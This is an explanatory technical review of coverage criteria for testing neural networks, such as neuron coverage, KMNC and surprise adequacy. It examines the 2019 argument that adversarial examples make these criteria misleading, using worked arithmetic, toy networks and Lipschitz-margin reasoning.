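# Are coverage criteria for neural networks inherently vulnerable to adversarial examples?

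## Background: coverage criteria and adversarial examples

Software testers can run a program on only a tiny share of its possible inputs, so they need a way to judge whether the inputs they chose, called the test suite, are thorough enough. A coverage criterion lists things that a test suite should exercise and measures the share it has exercised. Since 2017, researchers have devised dozens of coverage criteria for neural networks, the trained systems behind most image and speech recognition. In these criteria, the things to exercise are mostly ranges of the network's internal activity.

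Much of the early support for these criteria came from adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the model get them wrong. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma, Xu and Cao argued that adversarial examples lie all over the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural inputs (those collected from the world, not constructed to cause an error) are very sparse in it. If they are right, a high coverage score can be misleading. The extent of the problem depends on what each criterion counts.

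### Why testers measure code coverage

The simplest coverage criterion for an ordinary program is statement coverage, the share of its instructions that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is stricter and measures the share of possible outcomes of each "if" that the tests reach. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) cites a space-engineering standard that requires 100% statement coverage for software at two criticality levels.

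The coverage score relies on two assumptions. The first, homogeneity, is that inputs that run the same part of the code tend to fail or pass together, so one test can represent the others. The second, diversity, is that a test suite that covers more parts is more likely to trigger a rare error. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes both assumptions, and *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) calls them the "homogeneity-diversity wisdom" of coverage-guided testing.

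*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that misbehaves only when its input is the number 0xdeadbeef. A tester who draws 32-bit numbers at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion per draw of finding the bug. But a coverage report shows an instruction that no test has run, and the tester can work out which input reaches it and find the bug with a single test.

The argument depends on both halves. If inputs that share a part could pass or fail independently, one passing test would be weak evidence about that part, and marking it as covered would mean little.

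### Neural networks and adversarial examples

Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because the same code runs on almost every input. Pei and colleagues gave ten randomly picked inputs to each of fifteen networks and got 100% line coverage every time. What differs from input to input is the numbers that pass through the network's units, its neurons. These sit in layers, and each neuron combines the outputs of the layer before it. In the notation of Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, slightly simplified, a neuron's output is

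output = σ(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + b)

where the v's are the outputs of the previous layer, the w's are weights, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is an activation function. The commonest choice for σ is ReLU, which passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training sets the weights and biases; nobody writes them by hand. A network that sorts images into classes answers with the class whose neuron in the last layer has the largest value.

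Write C(x) for the class that the network gives to an input x, and suppose that the answer is correct. An adversarial example of x is then, in the definition of Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, a second input x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d and C(x′) ≠ C(x).

The first part limits the size of the change. Testers choose d small enough that a person would still give x′ the same label as x. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Ma and colleagues let each pixel's value change by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If no x′ within the bound changes the network's answer, the network is locally robust at x. Robustness in general is how well a model keeps its correct answers when someone perturbs its inputs. A change of similar size that leaves the answer the same is a harmless perturbation, which can't be distinguished from an adversarial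 one by size alone.

Finding adversarial examples is easy for anyone who can see inside the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the loss, which grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction to change each pixel to increase J. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in small steps. Two other attacks appear often in the coverage literature. JSMA uses the gradients of the class scores to push the input towards a chosen wrong class, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) searches for a very small change that still causes an error.

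### Criteria that look at one neuron at a time

Pei and colleagues proposed the first coverage criterion for neural networks in 2017. They reasoned that each neuron tends to pick out its own feature of the input, so a neuron that stays inactive throughout testing is like a program instruction that never runs. They imagined a classifier of faces and cars that mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Ordinary test photographs would rarely activate the "nose" and "red" neurons together, so the error would stay hidden.

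Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. For a set of neurons N and a test suite T:

NC = |{n in N : output(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x", but the paper's text and all later work use "at least one".) Discretisation divides a continuous quantity, such as a neuron's output, into a finite number of ranges. Each range, or combination of ranges, is a cell. NC uses the coarsest possible discretisation, with two ranges per neuron, and only the upper range counts towards coverage.

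In 2018 Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues made the cells finer. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, low and high. Then they cut the range between the two into k equal sections. k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) is the share of all these sections that the tests reach:

KMNC = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

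Outputs can also fall outside the training range. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) is the share of these outer regions that the tests reach, with two regions per neuron, one below low and one above high. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper ones:

NBC = (upper regions reached + lower regions reached) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC = (upper regions reached) / |N|

A small invented case makes the difference plain. Take a layer of three neurons and a suite of two tests.

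| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range in training | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 8 |
| Output on test 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Output on test 2 | 3.2 | 0 | 9 |

With a threshold of 0, neurons A and C are covered and B is not, so NC is 2/3, or 67%. With a threshold of 4, only C is covered, and NC is 33%. For KMNC with k = 4, each section of A is 1 wide, and the two tests fall in the first and fourth sections. Both tests fall in B's first section. Test 1 falls in C's second section (2 to 4), but test 2 gives an output of 9, which is outside C's training range and does not count towards KMNC. The tests therefore cover four of the twelve sections, and KMNC is 33%. The 9 does count towards NBC, which is 1/6, and SNAC, which is 1/3. Since these are ReLU neurons whose lowest training output is already 0, no test can reach their lower regions, and NBC cannot exceed 50% here.

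A single test covers at most one of each neuron's k sections, so it can cover at most 1/k of the total. With k = 1,000, a common setting, a suite needs at least a thousand tests for a full score. Coverage depends heavily on such parameters. Usman and colleagues measured the coverage of the standard CIFAR-10 test images on ResNet20, an image classifier. NC was 100% at a threshold of 0 and 14% at a threshold of 0.75, while KMNC was 99% with ten sections and 71% with a thousand. NBC and SNAC were about 6% each, as one would expect for test images that closely resemble the training images.

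### Criteria that look at several neurons together

Each cell so far is a single-neuron cell, defined by an output range of one neuron. A joint cell is narrower because it combines an output range from every neuron in a layer or network. The three neurons above, with four sections each, have 12 single-neuron cells but 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 joint cells, and each additional neuron multiplies the number of joint cells by four. No test suite can fill all the joint cells of a real network, so most criteria that deal with several neurons use less demanding alternatives.

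Top-k neuron coverage, also from *DeepGauge*, is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. (This k is unrelated to the k in KMNC.) In the example, C is the most active neuron on both tests, so top-1 coverage is 1/3. A companion measure counts the different patterns of top-k neurons across all layers that the suite has produced.

t-way coverage comes from combinatorial testing, in which engineers try out every combination of a few settings at a time because most faults involve only a few. Ma, Zhang and colleagues carried the idea over to neurons in 2018 under the name DeepCT. Each neuron is either on (output above 0) or off, and a group of t neurons therefore has 2ᵗ possible patterns. They define two scores:

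sparse coverage = (groups with every pattern reached) / (all groups)

dense coverage = (patterns reached, over all groups) / (2ᵗ × all groups)

In their example, four tests are run on four neurons, which form two linked pairs that always switch together. Of the six possible pairs of neurons, the two linked pairs show only two of the four on/off patterns, and the other four pairs show all of them. Sparse 2-way coverage is therefore 4/6, or 67%, and dense coverage is 20/24, or 83%. The same counting works for input features, and set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC) uses it to compare one data set with another.

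Sign-sign coverage derives from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which is used to test aviation software. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". In one test, a > 3 is true, b = 0 is false and c ≠ 4 is true. A second test differs only in that a > 3 is false. The decision changes from true to false, which shows the independent effect of the first condition.

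In the neural version a neuron in one layer plays the condition and a neuron in the next layer the decision. The sign of a neuron is positive if its value before ReLU is zero or more, and negative otherwise. Two tests cover the pair of neurons if

- the sign of the condition neuron changes between the tests,
- no other neuron in its layer changes sign, and
- the sign of the decision neuron changes.

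The score is the share of all such neuron pairs that are covered by at least one pair of tests in the suite. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the three neurons of a layer go from (0.4, 0, −0.1) to (−1, 2, −1) between two tests, so that only the first changes sign, and a neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14. The two tests therefore cover the pair made up of that first neuron and the one in the next layer. Sun and colleagues add three variants in which a large change of value replaces a change of sign, and they prove that any suite with full sign-sign coverage also has full NC. They also describe "safety coverage", a criterion with true joint cells, where each cell contains all the inputs that switch exactly the same neurons on and off throughout the network, but they consider it computationally infeasible.

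### Surprise coverage

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, objected that the earlier criteria "are fundamentally discretisations" and discard the distance between one input's neuron activity and another's. They offer two measures of surprise, which is how unusual an input's activation trace (the whole list of neuron outputs it produces) is compared with the traces of the training data.

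Likelihood-based surprise (LSA) starts from an estimate of how densely the training traces are packed around the new one. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small smooth bump on every training trace and averages the heights of the bumps at the new trace. If f(x) is the result, then

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

which is large where training traces are rare. Distance-based surprise (DSA) applies only to classifiers. It takes the distance a from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same class, then the distance b from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class, and divides:

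DSA(x) = a / b

A high value means that the input is far from its own class, relative to the gap between classes.

Kim and colleagues turn their continuous measure of surprise into a coverage score by dividing the scale from 0 to an upper bound U into n equal ranges. Surprise coverage is the share of these ranges that the tests reach, and it is called LSC for LSA and DSC for DSA. The ranges are cells too, but they divide one summary number rather than the neurons. The bound is necessary because surprise has no upper limit, and a very surprising input may not be a useful test, such as a photograph of a traffic sign given to an animal classifier. Testers have to choose U, and their choice affects the score.

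These criteria all measure how many entries on a list the tests have covered. Adding a test therefore cannot lower the score, and the order of the tests does not affect it. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) name both properties as core principles of coverage in their critical review of Neural Coverage (NLC), a later criterion that does not use cells.

### How researchers first validated the criteria

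A coverage criterion for ordinary programs is useful if it helps testers find bugs. Neural networks have no agreed list of bugs, and adversarial examples were the obvious substitute. Pei and colleagues instead took three networks trained for the same task and searched for inputs on which the networks disagreed, while also trying to activate neurons that no earlier input had activated. Starting from 2,000 natural inputs for each network, the search produced between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. The generated inputs covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial ones, as expected from a search that aims at coverage. A more informative experiment compared the search with and without the coverage goal. In the first of three runs on MNIST, the goal raised neuron coverage (NC) only from 69.4% to 70.6%. The generated images became more varied, with their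 average distance from the starting images rising from 237.9 to 283.3, but the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues considered this a good trade, since many disagreements may share one cause.

In *DeepGauge*, Ma and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples increase coverage. They measured coverage on the 10,000 MNIST test images alone, then on those images plus 10,000 adversarial examples made from them. On LeNet-4, a small digit classifier, the JSMA examples raised KMNC (k = 10,000) from 39.7% to 52.3%, NBC from 9.1% to 16.2% and SNAC from 13.5% to 27.7%. NC barely changed, which they considered a weakness of that criterion. Because adversarial examples expose defects, Ma and colleagues concluded that raising coverage could to some extent improve fault detection, but warned that higher coverage does not necessarily mean new defects.

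Kim and colleagues criticized earlier evaluations for concentrating on the correlation with adversarial examples, but part of their own evaluation has the same design. They added 1,000 adversarial examples from each of five attacks to the MNIST test images, one attack after another. LSC rose from 29.5% to 62.0%, DSC from 46.0% to 72.3% and SNAC from 10.9% to 57.3%, while NC rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. Neither Kim and colleagues nor the earlier researchers held the number of tests fixed, which Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) later objected to in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*.

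Criteria built on combinations were judged by the share of adversarial examples among the generated tests. Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten small digit classifiers and reached sign-sign coverage of 87% to 100%. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the resulting test pairs were adversarial. For DeepCT, the share reached 9.9% on the smaller of its two networks after the search had worked through all three hidden layers. Ma and colleagues compared DeepCT with random perturbation, but only on images where 10,000 random perturbations per image had already failed to produce an error, so the comparison favours DeepCT. Both searches also tried to keep each new test as close as possible to its starting image. Searching for such small changes is well suited to finding adversarial examples, regardless of what the coverage target contributes.

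Researchers have nevertheless kept proposing new coverage criteria. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) collected 89 papers from October 2017 to April 2025. For feedforward networks alone, in which signals run only from input to output, they list 48 criteria that use internal activity: 17 follow paths through several layers, 16 look at single neurons, 13 at whole layers and 2 at the connections between neurons. The number of papers per year dipped slightly in 2021, which they link to growing doubts about the reliability of existing criteria. It recovered from 2022 as researchers designed new criteria to try to address those doubts.

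## The 2019 critique and the claim that natural inputs are sparse

Kim and colleagues presented surprise coverage at the International Conference on Software Engineering in May 2019. In the same session, Li, Ma, Xu and Cao of Nanjing University argued that structural criteria, which count parts of a network's internal activity, could mislead testers. Their four-page paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, appeared in the track for new ideas, and they call their evidence a "preliminary exploration".

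They concluded from it that adversarial examples are "pervasively distributed" over the cells, while "available natural samples are very sparse". They therefore wrote that the fault detection earlier researchers credited to high coverage more likely came from searches already aimed at adversarial examples.

### Why the analogy with code might fail

The critique rests on differences between neural networks and hand-written programs. The same four researchers and two colleagues described these differences later in 2019 in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*. Programmers intend every instruction to be correct, whereas developers expect a trained network to get a small share of inputs wrong, because a network that fits its training data perfectly often does worse on new data. No one could feasibly interpret a network neuron by neuron, so developers learned little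 from a failed test about what to repair. A network's accuracy is meaningful only for a particular setting, since no learning algorithm beats all others across every possible setting.

Coverage also needs homogeneity and diversity, and Li and colleagues hold that adversarial examples break both assumptions. Homogeneity fails when a cell contains both a test that the network answers correctly and an adversarial example, because the correct answer is no evidence about the adversarial example. If such examples lie all over the space, a passed test is weak evidence about any cell. Sparse natural inputs undermine diversity. A tester who reaches new cells hopes to find new kinds of error, but most of those cells may contain no inputs that the network will receive in use. In the statistical terms of the later paper, coverage treats every cell as equally probable, so a tester who maximises it spreads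 the tests evenly over the cells, regardless of how the real data are distributed.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) summarise the critique differently in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* They write that the cells may be too coarse to pick out adversarial inputs, yet too fine for the natural inputs that a network gets wrong. The two reasons they repeat from the critique are that adversarial examples are distributed in a particular way around realistic data and that natural errors are rare.

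The two complaints are compatible because they concern different targets. For example, suppose a neuron's training range runs from 0 to 8 and is cut into four equal sections. A photograph gives an output of 3.0, and an attack moves it to 3.4. Similar small shifts in the other neurons add up to a wrong answer, but every output stays in its section, so coverage does not change. The tester can make the sections narrow enough to separate the two images, but if a cell combines the ranges of many neurons, hardly any two natural images will then share one. When every test has its own cell, the score is just the number of tests, so two suites of the same size get the same score however many errors they contain.

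Other researchers wanted finer criteria. Ma and colleagues argued in *DeepGauge* that a criterion must capture the minor differences in neuron output where adversarially triggered states lie. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) listed limitations of the existing criteria but asked for a more complete one, which would ensure that tests exercise every part of the network's decision-making structure. If Li and colleagues are right, more detail cannot solve the problem by itself, because a finer grid that separates adversarial examples better also spreads natural inputs more thinly.

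That dilemma is weaker if testers can choose what to divide into cells. Cells based on a feature closely related to errors could be both few and informative. In a later paper, Li and colleagues look for such a feature, but they face a milder form of the same trade-off. A feature that accounts for the network's errors more precisely tends to have more values, which makes it harder to represent all of them in a small sample.

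### The preliminary experiments

Li and colleagues compared the structural coverage of sets of natural inputs with the number of misclassified inputs in each set. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report that the experiment found no correlation, while the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) more cautiously reports no strong correlation. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* groups the experiment with another study and reports that neither found a significant correlation on natural inputs, although one did appear when the test sets included adversarial inputs.

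The wording matters because a real but weak correlation fits the survey's version and contradicts that of Pavlitskaya and colleagues, and an experiment can fail to reach significance simply because it is small. Natural errors are also rare enough to make any correlation hard to see. The digit classifier LeNet-5 in Li and colleagues' later paper classifies 98.7% of the MNIST test images correctly, so a random suite of 100 contains 1.3 errors on average, and about 86% of such suites contain no more than two. With so few errors, chance accounts for most of the difference between suites. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, reject the finding outright and offer their own results as counter-evidence, though they used a criterion that compares features of the test data with those of the training data.

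The conclusion about adversarial search concerns what causes a search to find adversarial examples. In the *DeepGauge* experiments, Ma and colleagues made adversarial examples with standard attacks and then measured their coverage, so coverage had no part in finding them. Pei and colleagues did optimize for coverage, but they also optimized for disagreement between networks, and in the run described above the coverage goal lowered the number of disagreements. According to Pavlitskaya and colleagues' account of the critique, coverage offers no advantage over conventional methods such as FGSM for generating adversarial examples.

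This is a fair objection to the early evidence, because a search that follows the gradient towards a wrong answer will find wrong answers whether or not it also has a coverage goal. But it does not show that coverage contributes nothing. Showing that would require running the same search twice, with the same starting images and budget, and switching the coverage goal off in one run.

### Counting the cells

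Simple arithmetic can test part of the sparsity claim. Take a network with m neurons, cut each neuron's range into k sections, and let a cell combine the sections of t neurons. The number of cells is then

(number of groups of t neurons) × kᵗ

and one input fills exactly one cell in each group. With n inputs, the share of cells filled is therefore

share ≤ n / kᵗ

whatever the number of neurons. (A result above 1 means that counting sets no limit.) For 100 neurons with 10 sections each, and a test set of 10,000 inputs, the figures are as follows.

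| Kind of cell | Number of cells | Cells that one input fills | Most that 10,000 inputs can fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron (t = 1) | 1,000 | 100 | All |
| Pair (t = 2) | 495,000 | 4,950 | All |
| Joint (t = 100) | 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 10,000 |

Inputs fill few of the joint cells because there are so many cells. Ten thousand inputs fill at most one in 10⁹⁶, and no realistic amount of extra data would change that. KMNC scores single-neuron cells, and ten well-chosen inputs could in principle fill all of them. Between these extremes, the limit depends on t, the number of neurons a cell combines. With ten sections per neuron, 10,000 inputs can fill at most a tenth of the cells once t reaches 5. If each neuron is only on or off, as in DeepCT, the same number of inputs could fill every cell up to t = 13.

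Counting gives only an upper limit on coverage, so natural inputs could still cluster in a few sections of each neuron. Usman and colleagues found that ordinary test images reached nearly all of ResNet20's sections with k = 10, which suggests that natural inputs do not cluster this way when the sections are wide.

A very large k lowers the coverage that a test set can realistically reach, even for single neurons. Ma and colleagues used k = 10,000 with 10,000 MNIST images, so full coverage would have required every image to land in a different section of every neuron's range. Even if each neuron's outputs were spread uniformly at random over its range, 10,000 images would reach only about 63% of the sections, and 20,000 would reach about 86%. Part of the rise in KMNC that Ma and colleagues saw after adding adversarial examples may therefore have come from doubling the number of tests.

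Whether natural inputs are sparse therefore depends on how "the space" is defined. Cutting every neuron's range into sections divides the space of possible activity into joint cells, and natural inputs are bound to be sparse among them. But KMNC scores each neuron separately and adds up the results, so a suite can reach every section of every neuron while leaving almost all joint cells empty. Sparsity among the joint cells does not automatically carry over to the KMNC score. The sparsity claim applies most strongly to criteria with true joint cells, such as Sun and colleagues' safety coverage, and to combinations of many neurons.

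Li and colleagues' later paper illustrates the difference. They divide the output of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 sections, and describe real data as sparsely distributed among the joint cells formed by combining these sections across neurons. To choose a representative sample despite this sparsity, their method compares the distributions one neuron at a time rather than across the joint cells.

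### Cells that no input can reach

An empty cell is a gap in testing only if some input could fill it, and many joint cells may be out of reach. Take a layer of 100 neurons that receives just two numbers from the layer before. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the two, so each of the nine boundaries between its ten sections is a straight line across the plane of possible inputs. The layer has 900 such lines, and the nine belonging to one neuron are parallel. They can divide the plane into at most

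1 + 900 + (4,950 × 9 × 9) = 401,851

regions, each corresponding to one joint cell. The other cells, out of 10¹⁰⁰, are impossible. Real layers receive many more numbers, and the count of reachable cells grows quickly with them. But across a whole network the restriction remains, because the outputs of the earlier layers completely determine those of the later ones.

Combinatorial testing has a way to deal with impossible cells. Cody and colleagues define t-way coverage as

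coverage = (valid combinations that appear in the data) / (all valid combinations)

so that impossible combinations do not lower the score. They describe each handwritten digit by four factors, among them its label and whether that digit has a closed loop. The labels 0, 6, 8 and 9 always count as having a loop and the others never do, so only 10 of the 20 conceivable pairs of label and loop are valid. A person can work this out for labels and loops. For the neurons of a trained network no such list exists, and DeepCT divides by all 2ᵗ on/off patterns, possible or not. A low score on such a criterion may mean that the tests are poor, or that the missing patterns cannot occur.

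### How widely adversarial examples are spread

Ten thousand adversarial examples also fill at most 10,000 joint cells, so as a set they are no denser than natural inputs. "Pervasive" must therefore mean something other than the number of cells filled. The critique's use of the word "available" suggests it means that an attacker can make new adversarial examples on demand, starting from any convenient image. The critique compares the adversarial examples that someone could make with the natural inputs that someone has already collected. This comparison is reasonable for a tester who wants to know what a suite might miss, but deciding whether adversarial examples and natural inputs lie in different places requires equal numbers of each.

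Cody and colleagues restate the critique more strongly, claiming that the vast majority of possible value combinations are adversarial. This does not follow from what Li and colleagues reported. If each of 1,000 cells held 99 inputs that the network gets right and one adversarial example, adversarial examples would be everywhere, but they would make up only 1% of the inputs, and no cell would be entirely adversarial. The weaker claim that adversarial examples are everywhere is enough to break homogeneity, because testing an input that the network gets right would not reveal the error in the same cell.

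The stronger claim also does not follow from the sparsity of natural inputs. A cell without natural inputs may be unreachable, or it may contain only harmless perturbations or images of pure noise, which have no correct label. An adversarial example must lie within a small distance of an input with a known correct answer, and the counting does not show that most cells contain such a point.

The restatement also blurs the difference between an input and a combination. A network misclassifies individual inputs, and a pair of factor values usually belongs to many inputs, some of which the network classifies correctly. In their experiments, Cody and colleagues use four factors with 10, 2, 4 and 25 values, which gives at most 458 valid pairs, so ten thousand images are not sparse in that space.

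### Four questions in one

"Are coverage criteria vulnerable to adversarial examples?" can mean at least four things, and different experiments answer them.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does full coverage leave adversarial examples unfound? | A search for adversarial examples after a suite has reached full coverage |
| Do adversarial examples raise coverage more than harmless inputs do? | Equal numbers of adversarial examples and harmless perturbations, of the same size, added to the same suite |
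| Does steering by coverage find more adversarial examples? | The same search with and without the coverage goal, on the same budget |
| Does coverage track errors on natural inputs? | Natural suites of equal size, with their coverage and errors compared |

If one adversarial example remains after full coverage, then full coverage doesn't guarantee that there are none. Once a suite reaches 100% KMNC, no further input can raise the score, so the score can't reveal any adversarial example the suite has missed. Code coverage has the same weakness. A test with x = 3 covers the instruction "divide 100 by x − 7" but misses the crash at x = 7. Testers still use code coverage because they treat it as a rough guide to what they have neglected and don't expect it to prove that bugs are absent.

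Both sides have used the effect of adversarial examples on coverage scores as evidence. Ma and colleagues took a rise in coverage as a sign that their criteria respond to defects, but Li and colleagues think such results overstate what coverage does. Humbatova and colleagues report that most studies still judge criteria by their response to adversarial examples, and that many existing criteria give sets of adversarial examples higher scores than the ordinary test set. Without harmless perturbations for comparison, that result doesn't show whether a criterion responds to the error or would respond to any change of that size.

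A criterion could react strongly to adversarial examples and still be a bad guide for finding them. If many harmless inputs also reach new cells, a search that rewards new cells will spend much of its time on those inputs. A criterion that reacts only weakly to adversarial examples might still push a search away from images it has already tried, and so help it find errors that a plain attack would miss.

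Errors on natural inputs are a separate matter, and coverage may correlate with them positively or negatively. Humbatova and colleagues point out that a test set that reveals faults well might have lower coverage if it concentrates on edge cases and leaves much of the input space untested. They also warn that a focus on adversarial examples could leave a network exposed to failures on difficult but ordinary inputs.

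How much each question matters depends on the purpose of the test. In a later paper, Li and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which looks for inputs that cause errors, however rare those inputs are, from operational testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in a given setting. They think the usual reasons for debug testing do not apply to neural networks, partly because some errors are expected. Their example is a hospital that wants to know how well a purchased model will classify its own patients' scans. No one is attacking the scans, and the hospital needs to know about natural errors. The case for debug testing is stronger than they allow for a face-recognition lock, because a burglar needs only one input that works and will search for it, however rare it is among ordinary faces.

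## Why a cell can contain adversarial examples, and when it cannot

A test suite can reach full coverage and still miss adversarial examples, even in a network with two neurons. Suppose the neurons pass on two inputs, x₁ and x₂, unchanged. Both inputs lie between 0 and 5, and the tester divides each neuron's range into five sections of width 1. The network answers A if x₁ is greater than x₂, and B otherwise. The correct answer is A if x₁ is greater than x₂ − 0.1, and B otherwise. The network is wrong only in a thin strip along its boundary, which covers about 2% of the possible inputs.

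The tester runs five tests:

(0.6, 0.5), (1.6, 1.5), (2.6, 2.5), (3.6, 3.5), (4.6, 4.5)

The test suite covers all five sections of each neuron, so KMNC is 100%. The network outputs the correct answer, A, on every test. But on the input (1.55, 1.60) it outputs B, while the correct answer is still A, because 1.55 is greater than 1.50. Neither coordinate differs from the second test by more than 0.10, and both values fall in sections the suite already covers.

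Using joint cells would not have exposed the error either, because the second test and the adversarial example lie in the same joint cell, where both inputs are between 1 and 2. Each of the 25 joint cells contains some inputs that the network gets right, so a suite with one test in every cell could still pass.

### What finer cells change

Cutting each input's range into k sections gives k² joint cells. The network's boundary runs along the diagonal through k of them, a share of 1/k. That is 20% for k = 5, 1% for k = 100 and 0.1% for k = 1,000. The share falls as k grows but never reaches zero, and the network gives both answers within each of those k cells.

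The one advantage of finer cells is that, when small enough, some lie entirely inside the strip of errors. This happens at k = 100, where 99 of the 10,000 joint cells contain only errors, so a suite that covers every joint cell is certain to find an error. KMNC does not guarantee this at any k, because a tester can always place k tests just on the correct side of the diagonal, one for each section, and get a full score without a failure.

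The 1/k share also applies only to two inputs. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, like an MNIST digit, with values from 0 to 1 and ten sections per pixel, and the boundary lies where the pixel values add up to half their maximum. The sum can vary by 78.4 within one cell but typically varies by only about 8 from cell to cell, so the boundary crosses more than 99.999% of the cells. With 70 sections per pixel, it still crosses about half of them.

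This is the best geometric case for Li and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples are everywhere, but the result depends on how many pixels the network combines. A boundary that depended on a single pixel would cross at most a tenth of the cells. A crossed cell also contains errors only if the network's boundary is in the wrong place, and most of these cells contain only noise, which has no correct label.

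### Cells that follow the network's own structure

In safety coverage, all inputs in a cell switch the same neurons on and off, so each neuron either outputs zero throughout the cell or computes a fixed weighted sum of the layer before. Weighted sums of weighted sums are again weighted sums, and the whole network is therefore affine there: each class score is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The difference between two scores has the form

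score of A − score of B = w·x + b

and the boundary between the two answers is the flat surface where this equals zero. Nothing stops that surface from crossing the cell. In the two-neuron network both neurons are on for every input, so the whole square is one cell. The single test (2, 1) gives 100% safety coverage and finds nothing.

Flatness makes an exact check possible. Sun and colleagues write an activation pattern as a linear program, a set of linear conditions that standard software can solve efficiently. Each neuron that is on must have a weighted sum of at least zero, and each neuron that is off must have a negative sum. They use the program to generate new tests, but a tester can also use it to check whether the network gives a single answer throughout a cell. The tester adds the condition that B's score is at least as high as A's and looks for a solution. If none exists, the network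 never answers B in that cell.

In lecture slides on the coverage criteria he developed with Sun and colleagues, Xiaowei Huang equates going through all activation patterns with formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network behaves correctly. That is right if we solve a linear program for each pattern, but not if we only run one test for each. Huang adds that a network can have more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns.

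### When one test can represent a whole cell

A simple condition guarantees that a cell has only one answer. Suppose the network answers A on a test x. The margin g(x) is A's score minus the highest score of any other class, and it is positive as long as the network answers A. The Lipschitz constant L of the margin is a limit on how fast it can change:

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

Let D be the diameter of the cell, the greatest distance between any two of its points. For every other point y in the cell,

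g(y) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖x − y‖ ≥ g(x) − L · D

So if g(x) is greater than L · D, the margin is positive throughout the cell, and the network outputs A for every input in it. If those inputs also share the same correct label, the cell has the homogeneity that coverage needs, because testing one input shows whether the network is correct on all of them.

In the two-neuron network, the margin for A is x₁ − x₂. If distance means the largest change to either input, L is 2, because raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 1 changes the margin by 2. The joint cells have a diameter of 1, so a test needs a margin above 2 to guarantee that its cell contains no adversarial examples. The test (4.5, 0.5) has a margin of 4, which is enough. The five tests in the suite each have a margin of 0.1, which is too small to rule out adversarial examples unless the sections are narrower than 0.05. A coverage criterion doesn't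 use the margin or L, so it marks a cell as covered whether or not the test provides this guarantee.

Single-neuron cells are worse than joint cells because each restricts one neuron and leaves the others free, so its diameter is about as large as that of the whole space. The cell "x₁ between 1 and 2" includes both (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 5), on which the network gives different answers. All ten single-neuron cells in the example contain such pairs, so no margin could guarantee a single answer throughout any of them. KMNC avoids the sparsity of joint cells by using single-neuron cells, but these are so large that a passed test doesn't show how the network behaves on the rest of the cell.

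### What safe cells cost

Making L · D small by shrinking the cells is infeasible for images. Halving the diameter of a box in 784 dimensions means splitting each side in two, which gives 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, smaller boxes, even if the original box is a small one around a single image. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sun, Huang and colleagues note that a few training inputs are enough for full neuron coverage, while full safety coverage is computationally infeasible. They offer their sign-sign criterion and its variants as a compromise, but safety coverage with one test per cell gives no guarantee, and a weaker criterion wouldn't inherit one anyway.

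The alternative is to make L small. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses 1-Lipschitz networks, which are built so that their outputs can never change faster than their inputs. Computing a network's exact robustness is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. For a 1-Lipschitz network, a lower bound follows easily from the margins, though the network may be more robust than the bound indicates.

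A bound on L also removes the need for a grid. If a test has margin g, the network gives the same label to every input within a distance of less than g/L. This region shrinks as tests get closer to the decision boundary, whereas the cells of a grid are the same size everywhere.

### Verification by discretisation

Some researchers have nevertheless used discretisation to prove that there are no adversarial examples, usually around one image at a time. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, search a region around an image in small steps, first in the input and then in deeper layers. They prove that an exhaustive search finds any misclassification in the region if the steps are minimal, meaning that finer steps would not reveal a change of class that is undetected at the endpoints. They concede that computing such steps is impractical.

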